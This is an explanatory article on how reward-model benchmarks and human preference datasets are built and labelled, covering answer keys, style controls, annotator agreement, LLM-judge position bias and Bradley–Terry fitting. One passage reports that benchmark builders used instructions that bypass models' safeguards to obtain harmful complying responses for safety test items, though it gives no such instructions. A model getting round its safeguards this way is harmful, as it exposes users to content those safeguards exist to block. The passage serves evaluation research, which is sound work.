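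The items on precise instructions add a constraint to a user's question, such as answering without the letter "u". A program can check whether a response meets the constraint but not whether it is good, and a poor response that meets the constraint isn't clearly better than a good one that doesn't. The builders therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped constraints that ruined the writing, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet.

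For maths, each model in the pool answered a question five times, and the most common answer became the provisional answer key. A small language model then compared the other answers with it. This method was unreliable on users' questions, because correct answers can differ in rounding, units or wording, so the builders checked every item themselves. One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response says it is acute and scalene, and the three wrong ones call it obtuse.

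The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that models should not simply carry out. The builders left out categories where people disagree about how a model should respond. Most recent models refused the remaining requests correctly, so to get responses that comply, the builders had to include models with weak safeguards and use instructions that bypass the safeguards of others. Each item compares one response that declines, at least in part, with three that comply. A reward model that always favoured refusals would therefore do very well. *RM-Bench* guards against this with 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the refusal is the wrong response.

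Focus items use altered prompts. In one item, the user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong responses discuss its effects on international relations and the environment, and changes in public opinion. Reward models can learn to spot such answers from suitable training data. One built on Tülu 3 8B scored 71.3% on Focus after training on one preference dataset and 93.7% after training on another.

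The ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer, such as "red", over another, such as "green".

The choice of models that write the responses can also favour some reward models. *RewardBench 2* had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers somewhat higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Qwen and Tülu. If most of the correct answers in a test came from one family of models, reward models from that family would have an advantage. The benchmark uses responses from 20 models.

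### Style variants in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* deals with the problem of authorship by having GPT-4o write both responses in most of its pairs. For coding and maths, the builders sampled several solutions and kept one right and one wrong. For chat, they used a long series of examples to get GPT-4o to put factual errors into its own correct answers, and annotators confirmed that the original was right and the altered one wrong. GPT-4o refuses the 284 harmful prompts in the safety section, so an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers, and the chosen and rejected responses to these prompts again have different authors.

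The builders then produced each response in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the chosen response has the more elaborate style in three, and the rejected response does in the other three. A reward model that judges only content should do equally well on all nine, so differences in accuracy measure how much style influences it.

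The control isn't perfect. In the chat section, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) in plain text, compared with 351 for the correct ones. A reward model that favors shorter answers would score better because of this, even when the styles match. The short versions of the same answers average 40 tokens, and a summary that short could leave out the sentence containing the error.

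### Votes and answer keys in Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues built their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, in two parts to measure both which responses people prefer and which are correct.

The first part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's vote. The researchers sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 leading models appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and drew the final set from what remained. The votes come from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages, and just over half the prompts are in English. The prompts and errors occur naturally, and the researchers can collect a fresh set whenever models change. The votes also reflect users' other preferences, including their taste in style and their dislike of refusals.

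The second part uses five older benchmarks that cover general knowledge, maths, science, coding and following instructions, and have answers a program can check. Four models each answered up to 500 prompts per benchmark, 32 times per prompt. The researchers generally dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were correct. Above 90% the prompt is too easy, and below 10% a correct answer may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning. This left 2,555 sets of 32 answers. For tests that compare two answers at a time, they drew five pairs from each set, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

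Both answers in such a pair come from the same model and the same prompt, so a reward model can't tell which answer is better from which model wrote it. But the program checks only the result, so an answer that reaches the right result by faulty reasoning is still labeled better.

### How large the quality gap should be

If one response in every pair is obviously worse, nearly all reward models pass and the test can't rank them. Closer pairs separate models better, but their labels are less certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the better response about 95% of the time if the responses' underlying scores differ by 3, but about 62% if they differ by 0.5.

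Some builders therefore limit the gap. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate responses from 14 models on a five-point scale and used only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 2.5. Others deliberately mix close and easy pairs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an AI agent's work on a task, including its messages, its tool calls and their results.

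About 70% of the trajectories are agents' natural attempts. Another 22% are altered versions, some made by slightly changing the agent's text in a highly rated trajectory while leaving the record of its tool use intact. The remaining 8% contain errors inserted by rule, such as repeating a failed request unchanged. Three LLM judges rated each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. The scores differ by 1 in a near-miss pair and by 2 or more in an easy pair. Because a one-point difference could be an accident, another judge compared the two trajectories directly, and the researchers discarded the pair if that judge disagreed. Their results divide planning tasks into "easy" and "hard" by length and complexity, not by score gap, so they don't show how much the gap matters.

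Wang and colleagues also tried to match the lengths of the chosen and rejected trajectories. In six of the seven parts of the benchmark, the average lengths are within about 5% of each other. In the 51 safety pairs, however, the rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens and the chosen ones 1,219. A preference for shorter trajectories would raise a model's score on those pairs, but the conventional reward models evidently didn't have one, since they scored only 49% to 59%.

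Limiting the difference in quality between two responses doesn't remove other clues to which one is preferred. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,948 pairs, plus a similar number of best-of-N items, from 118 counselling cases with six sessions each, drawn from published material and a synthetic dataset. They kept only pairs with a moderate difference in quality and removed replies of extreme length. However, the chosen response is always the counsellor's original reply, while a language model writes the rejected one. Each rejected reply has a subtle fault from one of 21 categories of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as a therapist who doesn't listen.

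Three licensed practitioners each judged 200 of the pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them, so the labels look sound. But every original reply comes from the source case, and every faulty one was written by one of ten language models told to make errors. As with the RewardBench maths items, a reward model could score well by recognising where a response came from. Adding fault-free replies from the same ten models would show whether reward models do this.

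### Choosing the pairs on which reward models disagree

The benchmarks above fix their pairs before testing any particular reward model. Luo and colleagues instead let the reward models' scores determine which pairs to label. Their method, Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions, rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then takes two reward models, A and B, and looks for the pairs of responses with the largest discrepancy:

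discrepancy = |(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|

Suppose reward model A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.2, and reward model B scores them 0.3 and 0.6. The discrepancy is the difference between the models' score margins, |0.7 − (−0.3)| = 1.0. An LLM judge then decides which response is better, and the reward model that agrees with it wins. A Bradley–Terry model uses these wins to rank the reward models rather than the responses.

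Two models can rank the responses the same way even when the discrepancy is large. If A scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.1 and B scores them 0.5 and 0.4, the discrepancy is 0.7, but both models score the first response higher, so neither wins, whatever the judge decides.

In the main experiment, 1,000 prompts with five responses each gave 10,000 possible pairs. The judge had to label only 450 of them, ten for each of the 45 match-ups between the ten reward models. The ranking of the reward models stayed nearly the same over five runs with different prompts and response models. Choosing the same number of pairs at random gave much less stable rankings, which is good evidence that the method uses judgments efficiently.

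The ranking is harder to interpret. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest scorer in the published results of *RewardBench 2*, came last and agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well the model handles unfamiliar material. The judge's preferences could also partly explain the result. When asked what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff, two models explained that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth. A Skywork reward model scored the shorter answer higher, while the judge chose the more comprehensive one. However, the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 pairs, so its preferences were at least not unusual.

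The 24.9% figure does not estimate accuracy on ordinary prompts, because the method picks extreme disagreements. The pairs also depend on which reward models are included. Adding an eleventh model would create ten new match-ups and require 100 more judgments. It would also change the agreement rates of the original ten, even though their scores for every response stayed the same.

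## Collecting judgments and combining them into labels

Once the pairs are ready, annotators judge them. A pair's label can change with the answer options, the number of people who see the pair and the rule for combining their answers, even if the responses and criteria stay the same.

### Scales, ties and forced choices

Forms that record the strength of a preference differ in whether they allow a tie. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale that Bai and colleagues used. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so annotators have to prefer one response.

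Builders often rule out ties to make annotators compare responses more closely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) ruled them out for this reason, after annotators had rated each response separately from 1 to 5. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the combined preference still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of these preferences probably reflect real differences that the ratings were too coarse to record. Others may be chance, since three people choosing at random would all pick the same response a quarter of the time.

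When two responses are equally good, annotators who are forced to choose may pick at random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that a reward model trained on such labels misjudges how strong preferences are. In a test set, no model's expected accuracy on randomly labeled pairs is above 50%. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference tell annotators who see a tie to slightly prefer the shorter response. This makes the labels less random, but those pairs then test whether a model prefers shorter responses.

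If annotators can declare a tie, the builder has to decide how to count it. Suppose 50 people prefer response A, 30 prefer B and 20 call it a tie. A's share is 62.5% if the builder drops the ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, rising to 21.1% for nearly equal models. Dropping ties therefore removes mainly close comparisons and makes the remaining ones look more decisive.

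Some forms also let annotators say that neither response is valid, instead of picking the less bad one.

### HelpSteer3-Preference from judgment to label

HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions helped judge them. Scale AI managed the work on general, science and coding pairs, and the company Translated managed the work on pairs in 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed experience as software engineers, and Translated's annotators had to be fluent in the language of the pairs they judged.

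The three to five people who judged each pair could search the web but not use language models. The guidelines set out four steps:

1. Skip unsuitable tasks, such as those that contain personal data or ask for medical advice.
2. Rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness.
3. Choose a point on a six-step scale, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) through −1 and 1 (slightly better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), or mark neither response as valid.
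4. Explain the choice in one or two sentences.

The written reasons help a builder check what the labels measure. Wang and colleagues counted keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% of the reasons and words about length or detail in 31.2%. For science pairs, the share mentioning correctness was 62.4%. A keyword count misses reasons that people phrase differently, so these figures are probably too low.

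To produce the labels, the researchers first removed every pair that at least one annotator had marked "neither response is valid". For each remaining pair they kept the three scores closest to one another. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise took the average and rounded it. The rule works like this:

| Annotators' scores | Scores kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
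| 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 (Response 2 is better) |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0 (no preference) |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Pair removed |
| −3, −3, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 (Response 2 is better) |

A majority vote would have favoured Response 1 in the second row, but averaging turns the two-to-one split into a tie. In the last row, two of the five annotators thought Response 1 was much better, but the label does not show this. The public dataset includes the pairs with a score of 0, but the researchers did not train reward models on them.

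Scores on Scale AI's pairs cluster around −2 and 2, while scores on Translated's pairs cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where the scores cluster around 0, and the coding prompts came from ShareGPT too. Whatever the cause, a builder who keeps only strong preferences would keep a smaller share of Translated's pairs.

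### Cohen's kappa

Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for the dataset. Cohen's kappa measures how often two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, and each picks the first response half the time. By chance they would both pick the first response on 25% of pairs and both pick the second on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

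The same 70% agreement can mean much less if both annotators favor one position. If each picks the second response 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa falls to about 0.06.

Weighted kappa suits graded scales because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. HelpSteer3-Preference uses quadratic weights, which square the distance between two scores, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. A weighted kappa therefore can't be converted into a percentage of matching verdicts.

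Kappa also depends on how the researcher treats ties. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 LLM judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. They report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. If there were two equally common answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the difference probably arises because their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa appears to include them.

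Kappa is still useful for comparing two ways of collecting judgments on the same material. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared pairs of images and also rated each image separately. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for comparisons derived from the ratings. This supports asking for comparisons directly, though the result may not hold for text.

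### How removing outliers raises agreement

The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference describes only the judgments that survived the filtering. HelpSteer2-Preference used nearly the same procedure, and its builders report kappa at each stage:

| Judgments included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| The three closest per pair, without pairs that span more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that average to 0 | 0.878 |

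No annotator became more reliable between the first row and the last. The increase comes entirely from leaving judgments out.

Agreement can be misleading when it is measured only on the votes a builder keeps. As an extreme case, suppose five people label each pair by tossing a coin. At least three must give the same answer, so the builder can always keep three matching votes. Agreement among those votes is 100% and kappa is 1, although the labels are random.

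The six-step scale has the same weakness. Among five scores, at least three must be on the same side of zero, and scores on the same side never differ by more than two points. A pair with five scores therefore always passes the test for disagreement, however divided the annotators are, and only pairs with three or four scores can fail it.

Extra votes often go to the most contested pairs. For the original *HelpSteer2* ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three annotators and added two more if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The extra judgments provide more information about a difficult pair, but they also make it easier to find three judgments that match.

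In the last row of the table, the three remaining annotators always favour the same response. The only opposite scores within two points of each other are −1 and 1, and any three scores that mix them average to 0 after rounding, so any response pair with such scores has been removed. The 0.878 therefore mostly measures agreement about how much better the chosen response is.

Dropping outliers can still improve labels, because some outliers are careless mistakes. Better instructions can also produce real gains in agreement. During the HelpSteer2 collection, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as the researchers clarified the guidelines and reviewers checked the work. But over the same period the researchers also started keeping only the three closest ratings and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from clearer guidelines.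 They left about half of all annotations out of the final dataset. Raw kappa, calculated before outliers are dropped, better indicates whether a new annotator would give the same verdict.

### What extra votes add

If each annotator is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers three correct votes, and the second covers two correct votes and one wrong one. The same reasoning for five votes gives these results:

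| One annotator is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |

If annotators are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five still gets almost a third of the labels wrong and costs five times as much as a single vote. One annotator who is right 80% of the time does better than those five. For questions with a factual answer, finding experts can therefore be more useful than collecting extra votes.

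In the top row, most annotators make the same mistake, for example because a false answer sounds more confident than the true one, so extra votes make the label more likely to be wrong. Shared errors also break the assumption of independence, so real gains are usually smaller than those in the table.

For matters of taste, more votes only make the label more likely to match the majority's preference. In the earlier example, where 69% of people preferred the longer answer about Paris, the chance of a match is 69% with one vote, 77% with three and 82% with five. The other 31% haven't made an error, and they would still disagree however many votes were collected.

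### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2025) obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out how much disagreement is error. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

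The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of causes. Three of them then classified 50 more from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear or incomplete request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
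| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response is an introduction written as the server, and the other displays a command prompt ready for input. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. Another prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Someone browsing for ideas might want the longer answer, while someone standing in a shop might want the shorter one.

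Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, with more than 75% influenced by things like complexity, length or an unclear prompt. Their examples make the general finding convincing, but the exact share is uncertain. The researchers looked for causes after seeing that people disagreed, and two responses can differ in length without that difference causing the disagreement. The researchers also agreed only moderately when classifying the disagreements, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again would help, because careless judgments should change more often than those based on a settled preference.

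Builders should treat annotators' mistakes differently from differences in taste. Correcting a judgment that overlooks a false statement improves the label. When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, the majority label records which taste was more common among them, and a different group could reverse it without anyone making a mistake. Models also have difficulty learning from such labels.

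### Cycles and partial rankings

When a prompt has more than two responses, judgments can contradict one another even if each one looks sensible. In a cycle, annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model's scores can match all three judgments, because A would have to score higher than itself.

Combined judgments can form a cycle even when every annotator is careful. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one.

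Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, had to resolve such conflicts for CheemsBench, a test set for Chinese reward models. It has 2,492 prompts with five responses each. Annotators compared three neighbouring responses at a time, in five overlapping groups, so they covered all ten possible pairs and saw half of them twice. Suppose they return these rankings:

- 1 beats 2 and 3, which are equal
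- 3 beats 2, which beats 4
- 3 beats 4, which beats 5
- 1 beats 5, which beats 4
- 1 beats 2, which beats 5

The algorithm draws an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beat, and arrows in both directions for a tie. It then finds loops and merges each one into a single group, repeating until no loops remain. Responses 2 and 3 form a loop because one annotator called them equal, and responses 4 and 5 form another because two annotators ranked them in opposite ways. Sorting what is left produces a partial ranking, with 1 first, 2 and 3 tied behind it, and 4 and 5 tied at the bottom. The two ties leave eight labelled pairs instead of ten.

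Merging is cautious, but it can discard a lot of good information. If annotators rank the responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a single verdict puts 5 ahead of 1, the loop includes all five responses, so they all end up tied and the prompt contributes no pairs. Across CheemsBench, about 71% of the possible pairs (17,600 of 24,920) have a preferred response. Some of the remaining pairs are ties that annotators chose themselves or involve garbled responses that they discarded.

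About 20% of the human judgments on prompts from public datasets conflicted with the final ranking, as did about 22% on prompts from real users. For GPT-4o, the figures were 26% and 32%. The human judgments had also been through more checks. Two annotators worked on each prompt separately, had to reach 90% agreement, and settled differences by discussing the guidelines. This process makes the labels more consistent, but discussion can also hide the kind of reasonable disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found.

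The work is slow even without these checks. The 29 annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day, so a single pass through the 12,460 comparisons would take the whole team nearly 11 working days.

### LLM judges and the order of responses

Many builders use LLM judges as annotators instead of people. Wen and colleagues tested how this affects quality by having GPT-4o label a second version of CheemsBench. They used 26 reward models to pick the best of 32 responses on other tasks. The reward models' scores on the human-labelled version predicted these results better, even on tasks where GPT-4o judged the chosen responses.

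LLM judges also tend to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, which is known as position bias. To check for it, a builder runs the judge twice on each pair, with the responses in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same response both times, the builder keeps the label. If not, the builder can record a tie, discard the pair or send it to a person.

Verdicts often change. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of advertising in chatbot answers, found that eight judges failed this check 31.4% of the time on average, and the best judge failed 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for the much older Llama 3 8B.

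Position bias also depends on the material. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs and chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues found that the same model chose one position in only about 54% of its verdicts. A builder therefore needs to run the check on the pairs being labelled rather than rely on a published figure for the judge.

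Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first response would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the test, yet it favoured one position about 69% of the time.

Random order prevents position bias from systematically helping one side. If a test file always lists the chosen response first, a judge that always picks the first response scores 100%, whereas with random order it scores about 50%. But randomising doesn't correct individual labels, so a builder who uses an LLM judge as an annotator still needs to show it each pair in both orders.

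People show much less position bias. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Even this gap may have another cause, since stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

Position bias changes the most verdicts when the two responses are close in quality. Suppose a judge scores response B 0.8 higher than A, then adds a bonus of 1 to whichever response comes second. The judge will always pick the second response. If B's lead were 2, the judge would pick B in both orders. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found this pattern when six judges compared school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart.

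Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs is a poor reason to reject a judge. Across the judges and two collections of texts, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated strongly with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking (0.90). The correlation for consistency on all pairs was weaker (0.56) and not statistically significant. This is a good argument for ranking texts, where errors on close pairs tend to cancel out, but those errors don't cancel out in a test set.

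An LLM judge can also be consistent about a pair that divides people. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed, so whether it named a winner was almost no help in identifying contested pairs.

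## Why few or conflicting judgments are hard to learn from

Suppose 100 people judge a pair of responses and 58 choose response A. The split might be luck, with people having no overall preference. Nearly everyone might prefer A, with many votes recorded wrongly. Or one group might strongly prefer A while a smaller group strongly prefers B. More votes would show whether A's lead is luck, and better checks would reduce recording errors, but neither would make the two groups agree.

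### How many votes show a preference

A builder can test for a real preference by comparing the vote with what coin tosses would produce. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of votes needed:

N = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is 0.5, the share that a coin toss would give A, and p₁ is the true share. The constant 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a preference where none exists (the significance level), and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting a preference that does exist (the power). If the true share is 60%, the formula gives (1.392 / 0.1)², or 194 votes. Correcting for votes being whole numbers adds another ten.

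| True share for A | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 69% | 52 |
| 80% | 20 |

The Paris pair, where 69% of people preferred the longer answer, would need 52 votes. Most datasets have between one and five votes per pair. Five people choosing by coin toss would all agree 6.25% of the time, so even a unanimous vote of five doesn't meet the 5% standard.

Pooling many pairs can still reveal a general preference, such as one for longer answers, but a test scores the reward model on each pair separately.

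### Responses that nobody has compared

Suppose annotators compare response A with B and response C with D, but never compare across pairs. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D wouldn't change the Bradley–Terry prediction for either pair, so the data can't show whether A is better than C. Scores are comparable only when a chain of comparisons links the responses.

A chain of comparisons isn't always enough. If A beats B three times out of three, a margin of 2 gives that result a probability of 0.68, and a margin of 5 gives it 0.98. A larger margin always fits better, so no finite margin is best. The same thing happens when a group of items never loses to an item outside the group (*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, 2021).

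Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite a result Ford proved in 1957: finite scores exist, and are unique apart from an added constant, if and only if a path of wins leads from every item to every other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the cycle prevents a consistent ranking but meets this condition, so the scores are finite and all three items get the same one.

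Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and preference datasets nearly always have fewer. Each response usually appears in only one comparison, so 10,000 responses come with 5,000 comparisons, when roughly 92,000 would be needed, ignoring constant factors. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast preference data with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each.

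Reward models avoid this problem by predicting scores from the text. What a model learns about clear explanations from one pair, for example, can then affect how it scores responses in other pairs. But the training pairs still have to cover the kinds of differences that matter in the test.

Han and colleagues show how the error in an estimated margin depends on how comparisons link the items. They treat each comparison as a one-unit resistor in an electrical circuit. Ten direct comparisons between A and B act like ten resistors in parallel, with a combined resistance of 0.1. If A and D are connected only through B and C, with ten comparisons at each of the three steps, the resistance is 0.3. The main part of their error bound grows with the square root of the resistance, so it is about 1.7 times as large for A and D as for A and B. Another part depends on how well connected the whole collection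 is.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connectivity to reward models that predict scores from text. Connectivity is low if two reward models could give almost the same margins on the training pairs and still score the test responses very differently. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a Skywork reward model:

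| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worse, despite their large margins. But both also focus on safety, while the test covers general requests, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. Four datasets are too few to tell which of these differences explains the results.

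Comparing responses to different prompts can link isolated pairs. Sun and colleagues found that this improved reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar to one another. However, they simulated the annotator with another reward model, which scores every response on a single scale. A person may have no such scale for comparing a good poem with a correct proof.

### One vote share, several populations

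Suppose 60% of people choose A with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.1. A's share of the votes is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A would get about 58% of the votes if 58% of people always chose it and the rest always chose B, or if everyone were lukewarm and chose A with probability 0.58. With one anonymous vote per person, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations.

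Asking each person to vote twice can distinguish a divided population from a lukewarm one. In the divided population, people in either group give the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. In the lukewarm population, the probability is 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%. By NIST's formula, about 18 people voting twice would be enough to tell 82% from 51%.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general method. They take the rate at which two people disagree and subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier vote. The difference measures lasting disagreement between people. It is 31 percentage points (49% minus 18%) in the divided population and zero in the lukewarm one.

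The method assumes that the second vote is a fresh judgment. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which would make a weak preference look settled. Leaving time between the votes and mixing the pair in with others should help.

A third possibility, which forced choices can hide, is that people often have no preference. Suppose that each time people see the pair, they have a 16% chance of preferring A and an 84% chance of having no preference, in which case they toss a coin. A again gets 58% of the votes (0.16 + 0.42), and people repeat their answers 51% of the time, as in the lukewarm population. Repeated votes can't distinguish these two populations, but a "no preference" button could, because people in this one would press it 84% of the time.

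Saravanan and colleagues simulated cases that had the same vote shares but called for different actions: averaging out noise, personalising the answer or asking for more information. A rule based on single votes did little better than guessing. Only a rule that also used repeated votes and abstentions reliably picked the right action. The simulation confirms the mathematics but can't show how common each case is among real annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that all these cases occur, since some judgments express stable preferences, some depend on how the question is asked, and some come from people with no preference.

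A majority vote labels A as better in all three populations, although 40% of the divided population would usually choose B. Tests built around individual users address this by using evidence about what each user wants.

### What the fitted score means when people differ

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the divided population gives A a margin of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. The larger group's margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in favour of A, and the smaller group's is 2.2 in favour of B, so the average preference across the population is 0.44 in favour of A, which is larger than the fitted margin.

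The two figures can even point in opposite directions. If members of the smaller group choose A only once in 1,000 times, A still wins 54% of the votes, but the average margin is now 1.4 in favour of B.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous preferences are not enough to recover people's average reward. When people differ, DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the alternatives. The paper extends similar conclusions to RLHF. A majority with mild preferences can therefore outweigh a minority with much stronger ones. Whether that is a fault depends on whether strength of preference should count and whether it can be compared between people.

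With only two responses, a single margin can always reproduce the vote share. With three or more, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all the vote shares. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest set of predictions that the Bradley–Terry model can make:

loss = constant + weighted average of [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

For each pair, p is the true probability that people prefer the first response, and q is the model's prediction. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero when they are equal. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Mathematicians call the result a projection of the true preferences onto the set of preferences the model can represent.

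The weights matter when the fit is imperfect. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of votes. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If A and B appear together ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, close to the actual 67%. But it also predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although C wins 67% of those votes. People's preferences are the same in both datasets, so the ranking changes only because of how often each pair appears.

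More data doesn't fix the errors in predicted probabilities that arise when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained models on up to 131,072 comparisons. When the assumption held, the predicted probabilities ended up 2.8 percentage points from the truth on average. When it didn't, they were still off by 6.6 points, even though the scores had settled close to the best available fit.

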